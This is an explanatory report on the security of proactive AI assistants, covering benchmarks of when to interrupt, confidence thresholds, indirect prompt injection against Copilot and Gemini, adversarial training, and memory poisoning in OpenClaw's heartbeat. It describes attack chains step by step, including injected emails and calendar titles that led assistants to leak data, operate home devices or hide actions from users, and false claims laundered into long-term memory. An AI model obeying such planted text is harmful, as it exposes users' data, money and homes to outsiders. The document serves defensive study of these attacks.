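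Liu and colleagues compared nine kinds of trigger by AUC, the probability that a trigger ranks a randomly chosen event that needs help above one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, TGL scored 0.738, and the best language model scored 0.668. Scores were lower for identifying events where any suggestion would be wrong, with 0.639 for TGL and 0.597 for the best language model. TGL took 11 milliseconds per event on a server. Language models that answered only yes or no took 40 to 79 milliseconds, and one that wrote out a task first took almost four seconds.

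Adding TGL, which chooses when to call the model and which items it should look at, to 14 language models raised the F1 score of their suggestions by an average of 16.7 points. Timing explains only a small part of the gain, and the choice of items mattered more. Replacing the ranked items with random ones while keeping TGL's timing lowered F1 by 8.6 points, whereas calling the model at every event with the same ranked items lowered it by 3.2.

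The case against using a language model for the wake decision is strong on computing demands and weaker on quality. The language-model triggers in the AUC comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, and software trained to predict human judgements scored the suggestions. With TGL, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 15% to 57%, but more than four in ten of its suggestions were still unwanted. TGL's score is also a poor estimate of probability, with an average calibration error of 0.334, so a developer couldn't use it directly as $p$ in the threshold formula.

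A network that outputs only scores has one security advantage, because an instruction in an email cannot make it write a reply or call a payment service. But it reads text such as file names and web addresses, and outsiders choose some of that text. An attacker could still write a subject line that raises the score and triggers the language model.

### Timing and acceptance in tests

PARE, ProPerSim and Coco each test whether an assistant helps at the right moment. PARE and ProPerSim use simulated people, whereas Coco was also tested in a week of real use.

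*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARE, which simulates a user moving through phone apps screen by screen. The assistant watches with read-only access and can propose a task. If the user accepts, the assistant gains access to every function of every app in the scenario. The benchmark has 143 scenarios and measures how often the assistant makes a proposal, how often the user accepts, and whether the task succeeds.

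The best of seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, completed about 42% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made proposals in 12.8% of turns and had 78.2% of them accepted. GPT-5 made proposals in 28.1% of turns and had 70.2% accepted, but its success rate was lower. Results also varied between runs, and Claude succeeded in all four runs on only 18.2% of the scenarios.

Nathani and colleagues also identify a problem with proposing too early. When an email arrives, the assistant receives the whole message, but the simulated user receives only a notification with the sender, the subject and some of the text. If the assistant makes a proposal immediately, the user has to judge it before reading the full email. In 17.8% of cases with Claude and 23.4% with GPT-5, the user set the proposal aside to look for more information. Most of these proposals were still unresolved when the simulation reached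 its ten-turn limit. In the dinner case, an assistant that waited until the user had opened the email would get a better-informed answer.

Acceptance depends heavily on which model plays the user. On a subset of 50 scenarios, GPT-5-mini as the user accepted 79.8% of Claude's proposals, while Claude as the user accepted 49.5%. Nathani and colleagues note that real people also differ in how much they trust an assistant, and that some would accept proposals without checking them. PARE has no banking app yet, and its figures come mostly from tasks such as messages, appointments and shopping, where errors usually do less harm than a payment to the wrong account.

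*ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how often to interrupt. The researchers simulated 32 people at home, each with a different personality and routine. Every 2.5 minutes, the assistant either recommended something or stayed silent. A language model playing the resident rated each recommendation, with one point each for content, frequency, timing, and a category covering communication and safety. At the end of each simulated day, the researchers trained the assistant on 200 examples drawn at random from all the recommendations rated so far.

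At first the assistant made about 24 recommendations an hour, one at every opportunity. Training reduced this to about six. The share of recommendations that scored at least 3 out of 4 rose from 51.06% on the first day to 71.51% on the fourteenth. Including earlier actions and recommendations in the prompt without the ratings helped very little, so the assistant needed explicit feedback to learn when to stay silent. It did worst with a simulated person who wanted analytical material only between 6 and 9 in the morning.

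Coco, the assistant in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), learns from how people respond to its suggestions instead of asking for regular ratings. A model on the user's hardware reads the screen and writes a summary of the activity, the user's probable intention, a reason and a yes-or-no decision about helping. Coco stores these summaries and uses GUM to derive longer-term statements from them. It treats a decision to help as correct if the user engages with the suggestion and wrong if they reject it. It also searches the record for missed chances to help, such as moments before the user got stuck or asked an AI for help. Without this search, Coco could avoid rejection by never offering anything.

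On a benchmark of recorded computer use, labeled by a language model playing four types of user, adaptation raised one model's F1 score from 0.186 to 0.483. Recall, the share of real needs that the system noticed, rose from 17% to 49%. The false-alarm rate also rose, from about 5% to 25%. Shao and colleagues call this slightly higher and explain that the original model had hardly ever offered help, but a fivefold increase is a substantial drawback for a user who dislikes interruptions.

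Ten people then used Coco for a week. An approximate F1 score based on their reactions rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten scored zero on the first day because none of Coco's suggestions helped them. The score counts missed opportunities only when the user asks for help while Coco is silent, so it probably leaves many out.

These measures show whether people want help at a given moment. A fraudulent request that arrives at the right time can score well on all of them, because acceptance in PARE, a high rating in ProPerSim and a thumbs-up in Coco all record that the user, or a model simulating the user, liked the proposal. In Coco, the thumbs-up would also count as evidence that it was a good moment to offer help. PARE's noise tests add spurious notifications such as promotions and spam, which can distract an assistant but do not imitate a genuine request. Wang and colleagues later used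 PARE, TGL and ProPerSim as settings for deliberate attacks.

### What each step discards

A system has to compress a message to turn it into a proposal, and some of that compression helps. When Shao and colleagues had Coco output only its decision, without the written summary, the same model's F1 score fell from 0.483 to 0.305. But each step also removes something the user might need to recognise the fraud. The table shows how the dinner email passes through a system like GUM and Gumbo.

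| Step | Possible result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the screen | "Dinner moved to Friday. Deposit to new account." | The sender's address, if the screen showed only a name |
| Form a statement | "The user has to pay the deposit to the new account." | The wording that made this someone else's claim |
| Retrieve context | The statement, the original booking and the user's budget | Lower-ranked statements, perhaps including one that the user has already paid |
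| Revise | One statement with a confidence of 0.9 | Whether the support came from two people or from one person writing twice |
| Choose a suggestion | "Pay the deposit." | Alternatives such as ringing the restaurant |
| Apply the threshold | Show the suggestion | The difference between barely passing and near certainty |

The wording changes subtly in the second row. "Someone has written that the deposit should go to a new account" is true even if the sender is a fraudster, but "The user has to pay the deposit to the new account" is true only if the sender is honest. A model that forms statements about the user tends to produce the second version because it is more useful when the sender is honest.

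GUM keeps some information about the source by linking each statement to the observations behind it, and Gumbo gives those observations to the model when asking it for suggestions. The link identifies the stream and the time, such as a screenshot on Tuesday afternoon, but not who wrote the words on the screen. A developer who wants to check the sender has to collect that evidence when the system captures the observation.

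The wording of a system's prompt can also cause alternatives to be left out. Gumbo asks its model for concrete suggestions, and "do nothing until the restaurant confirms" is an unlikely answer to such a prompt. PARE leaves some details open until after the user accepts a proposal. The proposal's goal then becomes the assistant's task, and the assistant can choose the specific parameters. A user who agrees to "sort out Thursday's deposit" may therefore never have seen an account number.

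### Confidence as a security check

Requiring the assistant to be almost certain before it pays gives poor protection against fraud, because the fraudster supplies part of the evidence on which the model bases its confidence. The requirement would still stop many ordinary mistakes, such as paying a deposit that the user was only considering.

Suppose that 19 out of 20 emails announcing a new account for paying a deposit are genuine. Before reading the details of such an email, the assistant should put the probability that it is genuine at 0.95. The email then names the right restaurant, evening and amount. If a well-informed fraudster would include these details as often as the restaurant would, they do not help to tell the two apart, and the probability should stay at 0.95. A language model is likely to raise it anyway, because everything in the message fits the data it has about the user.

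A second email from the same person can raise the assistant's confidence further. GUM's revision step raised its confidence from 6 to 10 after two observations of the same man's behaviour, which was reasonable because he had no motive to mislead the system. A fraudster's polite reminder is also another observation, but it is not independent of the fraudster's first email.

A phone call to the number on the original booking gives stronger evidence because the fraudster does not control the answer. Suppose the restaurant would confirm 99% of genuine changes and, by mistake, 1% of false ones. If it confirms this change, odds of 19 to 1 that the change is genuine become 1,881 to 1, a probability above 0.999.

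The sender can also influence the costs in the threshold formula. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 500 for a wrong payment, the assistant needs a probability of 0.99. If the email warns that the restaurant will cancel the table tonight, the model might set the cost of doing nothing at 300, which lowers the threshold to 500/805, or about 0.62. The original estimate of 0.95 now exceeds the threshold, although the assistant has learned nothing new about who owns the account.

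Even an accurate confidence estimate may not cover everything an action depends on. The assistant can be right that the user wants to pay the deposit but wrong about the account. Predicting that the user would agree is also different from having their permission, just as a bank clerk who correctly guesses a customer's wishes still needs an instruction. Confidence measures how plausible something looks given the evidence, while authority depends on who supplied the evidence and what the user has allowed.

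Calibrating confidence scores on ordinary mail doesn't solve this either. If statements given 0.99 confidence are wrong 1% of the time, that rate holds for the mix of messages in the test. An attacker can revise a message until it scores well and send only that version, so the error rate among hostile messages can be far higher.

Confidence scores help a system choose among suggestions, decide when to interrupt and hold back doubtful actions. The system can safely let a low score block a payment, as long as a high score never replaces the checks on the account and the user's permission.

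## Instructions hidden in observed content

Besides supplying false evidence, a fraudster can put instructions in an email that determine what the assistant attempts. Researchers have demonstrated this attack, called indirect prompt injection, against assistants from Microsoft and Google.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A database query can have a slot for a customer's name, and whatever the customer types there remains a name. A language model has no such slot, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) explain in *AgentSecBench*. The application joins the trusted instructions $I_T$, from the developer and the user, to the untrusted observations $O_U$, such as emails, web pages and tool results:

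$$z = \mathrm{concat}(I_T, O_U)$$

The model reads $z$ as one sequence, and any part of it can influence any word of the output. A developer can put markers around an email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This makes the model more likely to ignore an instruction in the email but does not guarantee it, because the markers are only more text in the sequence.

The developer wants the model to use the facts in an email and ignore the commands, but ordinary sentences mix the two. For example, "Please confirm by Wednesday" is both a request and evidence of what the sender wants.

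Recognising hostile text isn't enough either. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that current agents can often identify an injection when asked directly, yet still act on it while using tools.

### Who can write to each channel

Email accepts text from any sender, and calendar invitations can be nearly as open. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) suspect that most people keep the default setting. They also point out that a known sender, such as a colleague or former friend, may be the attacker.

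Notifications can carry text from any app's users, and their short length offers little protection. In many of Nassi and colleagues' demonstrations, the hostile text fitted into a meeting title.

The text in a shared document may come from anyone who can send the user a file or edit one the user already trusts. If ten friends can edit the guest list for the dinner, any of them could have written the text in it.

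*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that included eight scenarios in which an agent worked from screenshots. The organisers placed the attacks in spots such as sidebars and advertisements on otherwise normal booking and approval pages.

The microphone can pick up anyone speaking nearby or any loudspeaker. Nassi and colleagues include images and audio in their definition of hidden-instruction attacks, but demonstrated the attacks only with emails, invitations and shared documents.

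### Three attacks on working products

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, an account from Aim Labs, the research group that found it. The attack had five stages:

1. An outsider emailed an employee. Any sender's address would do.
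2. Microsoft's injection detector examined the email and let it through.
3. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
4. The model followed the instructions in the email and put confidential information into its answer.
5. When the employee's software displayed the answer, it automatically sent that information to the attacker's server.

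Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and the files it had retrieved. Ravia knows of no setting that would have let a company's administrators prevent this. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, said that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* discloses a later command-injection flaw in Copilot, since fixed, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

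The attacks on Gemini affected physical devices as well as data. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Google's assistants, using only their own accounts. After the user asked a routine question, such as what was on this week's calendar, Gemini read a title containing hostile instructions and followed them. In different demonstrations, it deleted an appointment, switched on a boiler, opened windows and streamed video of the user. Google had isolated the component that reads the calendar from the one that controls home devices. But a central model directs both, and the hostile instructions reached that model through the calendar component's output.

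In a statement in the paper, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with filmed demonstrations on production systems. The company responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected text. Using their own scoring scheme, Nassi and colleagues had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and they estimate that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

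GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, researchers at Noma Security planted instructions in a shared document, calendar event or email. When an employee ran a routine search, Gemini retrieved the item and searched the company data it could access for sensitive terms. Displaying the response sent the results to the attacker. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness.

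| Attack | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Published | Ordinary query needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Yes, a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email |
| Gemini invitations | 22 February 2025 | Before publication, according to Google | August 2025 | Yes, such as a question about upcoming events |
| GeminiJack | June 2025 | By December 2025 | 8 December 2025 | Yes, a routine workplace search |

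The researchers call EchoLeak and GeminiJack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sends, though the victim does have to use the assistant. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explicitly assumes an employee who at least occasionally asks Copilot something. Nassi and colleagues use the term "1/2-click", reasoning that people check their mail and meetings many times a day anyway.

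### When nobody has to ask

In all three cases, the attacker had to wait for the user to ask a question. A proactive assistant can act without one, so the attacker can send the message while the user is asleep, or on the afternoon of the dinner, when the user has little time to ring the restaurant. If the wake decision discards the message, the attacker can send another.

Odd behaviour is also harder to spot when there is no request to compare it with. If someone asks for a list of meetings and the boiler comes on, something has clearly gone wrong. Ying and colleagues' system makes a similar comparison in software, rejecting tool calls whose goal the user's request does not support. But a proactive assistant is supposed to come up with goals that the user has not stated, so an unexpected offer to pay a deposit looks like normal behaviour.

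The user may see no sign of the attack. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues counted a success only if the agent's final response also hid what had happened. An attack is easier to hide when the user hasn't asked for anything, because a proactive assistant is silent most of the time even when it is working properly.

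Restricting background work to reading helps if the restriction covers every way data can leave the system. Copilot could not send email on its own, but EchoLeak still got data out because the software displaying the answer contacted an outside server. A read-only assistant therefore also needs limits on what its interface loads when showing a proposal.

### Three kinds of harm

An injected instruction can cause three kinds of harm, and each calls for a different safeguard.

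- An unauthorised action is something the user has not allowed, such as deleting Friday's appointments after reading the dinner email. Narrow permissions can prevent it.
- A data leak gives information to someone who should not have it, for instance by attaching a bank statement to the reply. Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make this possible: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. A proactive assistant that reads mail meets the first two by design, so the developer has to control the third.
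- A legitimate action with a false parameter is one the user wants, carried out with a detail the attacker chose. The deposit really is due, and the assistant pays it to the fraudster's account.

The false parameter is the hardest of these to catch. If the user has allowed the assistant to pay deposits, the permission covers this payment, and no private document leaves the mailbox. Ying and colleagues describe a similar attack in which the assistant uses the email tool the user asked for but sends to a different recipient. Their defence compares the details of an action with those given by the user or established earlier in the task. In the dinner case the user never gave an account number, so the comparison needs another trustworthy record, such as the original booking. The email may not contain an instruction to the model, since a false statement about the account can be enough.

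Test results can also fail to distinguish these harms. Alpay and Alpay measure whether hostile text changes the task, makes the model reveal a protected secret or leads it to select a forbidden action. Paying a deposit is not forbidden, so a list of allowed actions would permit the payment to any account.

### Input detectors

An input detector is a separate classifier that blocks or removes suspected injections in incoming text before the main model reads them. It can stop crude attacks with little compute, and a developer can add one without retraining the main model.

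Attacks are hard for the classifier to detect because legitimate email is also full of instructions. Customers ask for refunds and colleagues ask for files, so a request alone doesn't indicate an attack. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, while the possible topics, tones and languages are almost unlimited.

Ying and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with 629 attack cases. Without a defence, the agent completed 85% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack, and the most effective attack succeeded 45.14% of the time. A detector based on the language model DeBERTa cut that attack's success rate to 3.55%, but normal task completion fell to 40%. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, cut the success rate to 0.28%, and task completion fell only to 62.5%. But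 on a second set of tests, where the hostile text came in the user's own input, attacks succeeded between 82% and 97% of the time despite the same DeBERTa detector.

False alarms matter more when an assistant reads everything. Suppose it processes 3,000 messages a month, one of them hostile, and its detector misclassifies 1% of both honest and hostile messages. It will probably catch the attack, but it will also block about 30 honest messages. A user who asked for a particular email would notice that it was missing, but one who relies on the assistant to flag changes of plan might not, and could turn up on the wrong evening.

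The attacks in this comparison were also fixed and written by hand, but a real attacker can adapt a message to the detector, as they can to a confidence score. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. A detector's score on a fixed set, which attackers may also have read, shows how well it handles known attacks.

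### Training models to resist

Developers can also train the main model to resist hidden instructions. One approach, the instruction hierarchy, ranks text by source, with system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool responses last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. But the model has to apply the ranking itself, so persuasive enough text can make it follow a lower-ranking instruction.

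Adversarial training gives the model practice against attacks. A fixed collection soon stops being useful, because the model learns the patterns in it and remains vulnerable to new ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained an attacking model alongside the models that defend:

1. The system selects a task and a place where an outsider could realistically write, such as a search result or a downloaded file.
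2. The attacker receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. It tries texts on the defender, observes the results and revises.
3. The system inserts the attacker's final text into the task. Checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not reach.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.
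5. Training updates both models, and the process repeats with harder attacks.

OpenAI used about as much computing power as it did for some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red's attacks reliably succeeded against the company's models up to GPT-5.5, and in scenarios from the 2025 competition it found more working attacks than the human participants did. It also successfully attacked an AI-run vending machine outside the simulations.

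OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and, in July 2026, called it the company's most robust model yet. This is probably real progress, but the evidence comes from the developer, and Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". OpenAI had used precursors of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.2, but GPT-Red, a stronger attacker, still broke the models that came before GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the next attacker.

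GPT-Red's training also assumes that the attacker controls one tool response or a small set of files. A proactive assistant may read several messages from the same person over a week, along with a document that person has edited. An attacker could split an attack across the messages and the document.

### A low success rate is not a guarantee

The broadest evidence on how often such attacks work comes from a competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues. In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust.

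Participants had two advantages that a real attacker usually would not: they could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not follow up after the agent responded. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all of them are now about a year old. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, says that the organisers repeated the competition through August 2026 and describes a new bug bounty that targets complete production agents.

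Even the best rate in the 2025 competition leaves room for a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 200 attempts and 92% after 500. Real attempts are not independent, and a user might notice 200 strange emails. But an attacker with an account on the same assistant can test messages privately and send only one that worked. That message's chance of success may be far above 0.5%, because the average includes all the failures. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Some strategies also worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

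Alpay and Alpay offer a formula that separates resistance from prevention. Let $q$ be the probability that the forbidden content is still visible to the model after a defence has acted. The probability of a violation is then

$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}$$

where $p_{\text{open}}$ is the probability of a violation when the model can see the content and $p_{\text{closed}}$ the probability when it cannot. Training and warnings lower $p_{\text{open}}$ but leave $q$ at 1. A defence that removes the content lowers $q$ itself. Alpay and Alpay ran their experiments only on two very small models, but the formula does not depend on model size.

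An assistant that has to read strangers' email cannot reduce $q$ to zero. Another safeguard can check each action the model proposes before it is executed. If this check misses at most a fraction $r$ of the violations that the model proposes, the risk that a harmful action is executed is at most $rR$. Suppose an attacker finds a text that raises $R$ from 0.005 to 0.5. If $r$ is 0.001, the risk of execution is still at most 0.0005.

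Such a low $r$ is realistic when the check can recognise a violation without interpreting the email. Software can block every deletion, or every message to an address outside the user's contacts. To check the deposit, it would need a record of which account belongs to the restaurant, and that record would be wrong if the assistant had copied it from the fraudster's email.

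## Memory and the loss of provenance

Memory spares users from repeating their preferences and plans. But saved text often lacks provenance, so the assistant can present a stranger's claim as fact weeks later. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes the general point that writing untrusted content to memory turns an attack on one run into a long-lasting failure.

### How a claim loses its source

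Suppose the dinner email reads "The deposit now goes to account 4471", and the assistant's summary of the day includes "Deposit account changed to 4471" without naming the sender. That night the assistant merges this with an older note, based on the user's own words, that the restaurant wants a deposit for large groups. The result is "The restaurant takes group deposits to account 4471". Half of this sentence came from the user and half from a stranger, but the wording doesn't show which is which. The assistant then loads it into a new conversation beside the user's real preferences.

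*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this process memory provenance laundering. Summarising can remove the suspicious wording and the evidence that the source had no authority, while keeping the part that triggers an action. A filter that scans the memory later may therefore find nothing wrong.

A summary is one way to launder a claim, and *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes two more. A trusted tool can repeat the claim, as when the assistant puts the account number in a calendar entry and later reads it back. An attacker can also manufacture corroboration by sending the same number from a second address. In the paper's tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences, which judge a memory by its content or by how the system derived it. The paper's own design fixes the origin of each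 memory when the system writes it, and no attack succeeded against it on the designers' own benchmark.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal AI agents that spread quickly in early 2026. Its agents connect to messaging apps, use tools and keep their memory in text files. A mechanism called the heartbeat wakes the agent regularly to look for anything that needs attention. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, describe how it worked in the version of 24 January 2026:

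1. A scheduler starts a run without any message from the user. The default interval is now 30 minutes for most users, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*.
2. The software sends the model a standard prompt to check its list of background tasks. The model processes this like another message from the user, in the same session as the user's conversation.
3. The agent may read email, group chats, news feeds or social platforms. Whatever it reads enters the session's context.
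4. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a fixed code, HEARTBEAT_OK, and the software suppresses the reply. By default the chat also hides the prompt and the tool results, so the user sees only alerts.
5. The user returns and carries on with the conversation. The model now has the background material in front of it too.
6. The user may ask the agent to save what it has learned, or the agent may save notes itself before the software compresses a long session. Long-term notes go into a file called MEMORY.md, which the software loads at the start of later sessions.

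The shared session lets an agent use the morning's conversation to judge whether a new email matters to the user. But the user may never learn that the agent read the email, and so would have no reason to suspect the email as the source of the error when a related answer turns out wrong.

### How often false claims reached memory

Zhang and colleagues divide the risk into exposure, memory and behaviour. The agent reads a false claim in the background, and the claim stays in the session or moves into long-term memory, then changes what the agent tells the user. The attacker needs neither hidden instructions nor access to the agent.

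To test this safely, the researchers built MissClaw, a replica of Moltbook, a social platform where most of the users are AI agents. They posted false claims there in three domains, with three tasks in each:

- In software security, a post recommended a version of a real package with a known vulnerability.
- In finance, a post favoured one of two fictional cryptocurrency services and left out its serious weakness.
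- In academic references, a post praised a paper that does not exist.

An answer counted as misled if it cited the invented paper or recommended the flawed option without mentioning the risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The same model ran all five agents, which differed only in persona: Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise and Skeptical.

The first test measured short-term influence. The agent read a post during a heartbeat and answered a related question straight afterwards, in the same session. The highest share of misled answers was 61%, from the Bold agent when a moderator had written the post and every comment endorsed it. The average across the five personas was about 47%, and the Skeptical agent's rate was 17%. Agreement among the commenters had more effect than the author's status, which favours attackers because extra accounts are easier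 to get than a moderator's role. Giving the Bold agent web search left its overall rate unchanged. Agents could decide whether to search, and some trusted the post even after searching.

The long-term test used the same strong social signals. After the heartbeat, the agent did unrelated tasks, and the user then asked it to save its memories. This request ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction to review the session and save useful findings in MEMORY.md. The researchers then started a new session and asked the question without mentioning the post. In another version, the false post was one of 20 in a feed that kept growing, and OpenClaw's normal trimming of old tool results remained active.

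| Request to save | Claim saved, single post | Misled later, single post | Claim saved, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit instruction naming the file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

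Each percentage is a share of all runs with that request, including runs in which the agent saved nothing false. The "misled" columns are for agents without web search. With search, the 75.6% figure fell to 42.2% and the 17.8% figure to 11.1%.

The figures are consistent with 45 runs per request, one for each combination of nine tasks and five personas. If so, with the most explicit request, the agent saved the claim in 41 runs and gave a misled answer in 34, so a saved claim misled it about five times in six. With dilution, it saved the claim in 13 runs and gave a misled answer in 8. These small numbers probably explain why the direct instruction led to fewer saved claims than the polite request in the diluted feed.

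The headline rates of 91% and 76% are therefore close to a worst case, since they require a single post that the agent goes to directly, unanimous comments and an unusually thorough request to save. The rates for a casual hint are a better guide to ordinary use, though 4.4% is still high for an attack that can reach many agents with one post. When nobody asked the agent to save anything, it saved none of the false claims. The researchers did not test some OpenClaw variants that write to memory more readily.

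They did not test email or payment redirection either, though they mention that a stronger attacker might try the latter. An email about a booking the user really has made would not have to compete with 19 other posts on the same subject. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might detect such attacks more often.

### Changes since the January version

OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, proposed on 16 February, cuts the session transcript back to its earlier length when a heartbeat run ends with the fixed code, an empty reply or a duplicate, according to the change notes. Runs that produce an alert stay in the transcript. The agent would probably alert the user that dinner has moved, so the fraudulent email would stay in the transcript too.

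In March, the developer George Zhang added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session, giving lower cost as the reason (Zhang, 2026, *Heartbeat*). The option is still off by default. OpenClaw also keeps some silent results as context for the user's next message, so background material can still enter the conversation without the user seeing it.

A larger change came with OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, which labels each piece of indexed memory by origin. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists four labels: "owner" for what the user typed, "agent" for what the agent derived from it, "untrusted" for external content, and "system" for instructions from the software. The software stores the labels in a database, separate from the text, so an email that claims to come from the owner cannot change its own label. A scheduled process called dreaming merges notes into MEMORY.md and excludes untrusted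 and system material before it reaches the model. Sessions classed as heartbeats cannot supply material for long-term memory, although the documentation does not make clear whether this covers a heartbeat inside the main session.

If a tool marks its result as coming from the network, everything the assistant writes in the rest of that turn is also labeled untrusted. OpenClaw's *memory architecture* describes an earlier design in which the assistant's summary of a web page inherited the label of whoever had started the turn. The protection still depends on the tool marking its results correctly. If a mail tool failed to mark its results as external, a summary of the dinner email could get a trusted label.

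The documented rules appear to leave another gap. The untrusted marking ends when the user sends a new message, but the email may still be in the session. If the user then asks the assistant to save anything important, the assistant writes to memory in a turn that belongs to the owner and contains no network result, so a claim saved from the email would count as trusted. Zhang and colleagues' long-term test used this sequence. Only a new test could show whether another part of the software catches the problem.

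After an upgrade, files that OpenClaw had not tracked before the release keep their existing classification, so a claim saved in January could still load as trusted. OpenClaw's *Provenance* states that it does not claim immunity to every poisoning attack and that the exclusions do not stop tools from writing directly to files.

### The deposit, a month later

Suppose the user reads the alert about Thursday's dinner, rings the restaurant for another reason and pays the deposit by card. The first fraud attempt fails, and nobody notices it. But the assistant has saved "The restaurant takes group deposits to account 4471".

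A month later, the user asks the assistant to book the same restaurant and pay the deposit. The assistant finds the account number in memory and fills it in. The payment passes a check against the user's request, because the user did ask for it. A standing permission to pay restaurant deposits also covers it. An input detector that scans new messages for indirect prompt injection does not catch the fraud, because the fraudulent email arrived weeks ago and the saved sentence contains no instruction. If the assistant asks for approval, it can truthfully say that it is using the account on file.

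This makes the delayed version more dangerous than the original email. The user might have been suspicious of an unrequested payment prompted by a recent message, but this time they expect to pay.

### Separate sessions for background work

Running each heartbeat in a fresh session keeps the background reading out of the user's conversation. OpenClaw estimates that it also reduces a heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, to between 2,000 and 5,000.

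The drawback of an isolated run is that it lacks the context of earlier conversations. If the user mentioned an hour ago that dinner was off, the assistant may still send an alert about it. A developer could supply the run with a short list of current plans, but would have to decide beforehand what might matter.

Isolation also fails if the background session can write to the same memory files as the main one. In the dinner case, that session could save the account number without touching the user's conversation. Even an alert that mentions the new account brings the claim into the main session, so the software should label the alert's text as derived from outside content.

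### Labels that survive summarising

Source labels address laundering more directly if ordinary code maintains them, because a model that summarises an email can drop or change a label as easily as any other text. GUM's links from statements to observations are a start, but they don't record the author.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes that summarising should never increase a source's authority. If a memory $m$ combines items $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and $a$ is the authority of each to support an action, one way to write the rule is

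$$a(m) \le \min_i a(m_i)$$

The merged sentence about group deposits would then have no more authority than the email. The system in the paper treats a memory's usefulness separately from its authority, and checks the memory's source against the risk of the action it would support. The assistant could use the sentence to remind the user that a deposit is due, but not to choose where the money goes.

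When the lowest trust label is applied to mixed text, one untrusted line can make a larger body of trusted text unusable. The loss depends on how much text shares a label. OpenClaw keeps a single trust record for the whole of MEMORY.md when the agent edits the file directly. If the agent does so after reading a web page, the whole file becomes untrusted, and OpenClaw stops loading it automatically, according to *Memory provenance and deletion*. The assistant would then lose access to the user's other long-term notes along with the bad one, unless someone explicitly searched for them. An attacker might exploit this to make the assistant less useful.

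Labeling each stored statement with its source limits the loss of provenance, but the labels add maintenance work. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes MEMIR, which stores separate records with their sources instead of plain text. Writing the extra records requires more computing. MEMIR outperformed existing memory systems on two benchmarks of long conversations, so keeping sources may also improve ordinary recall.

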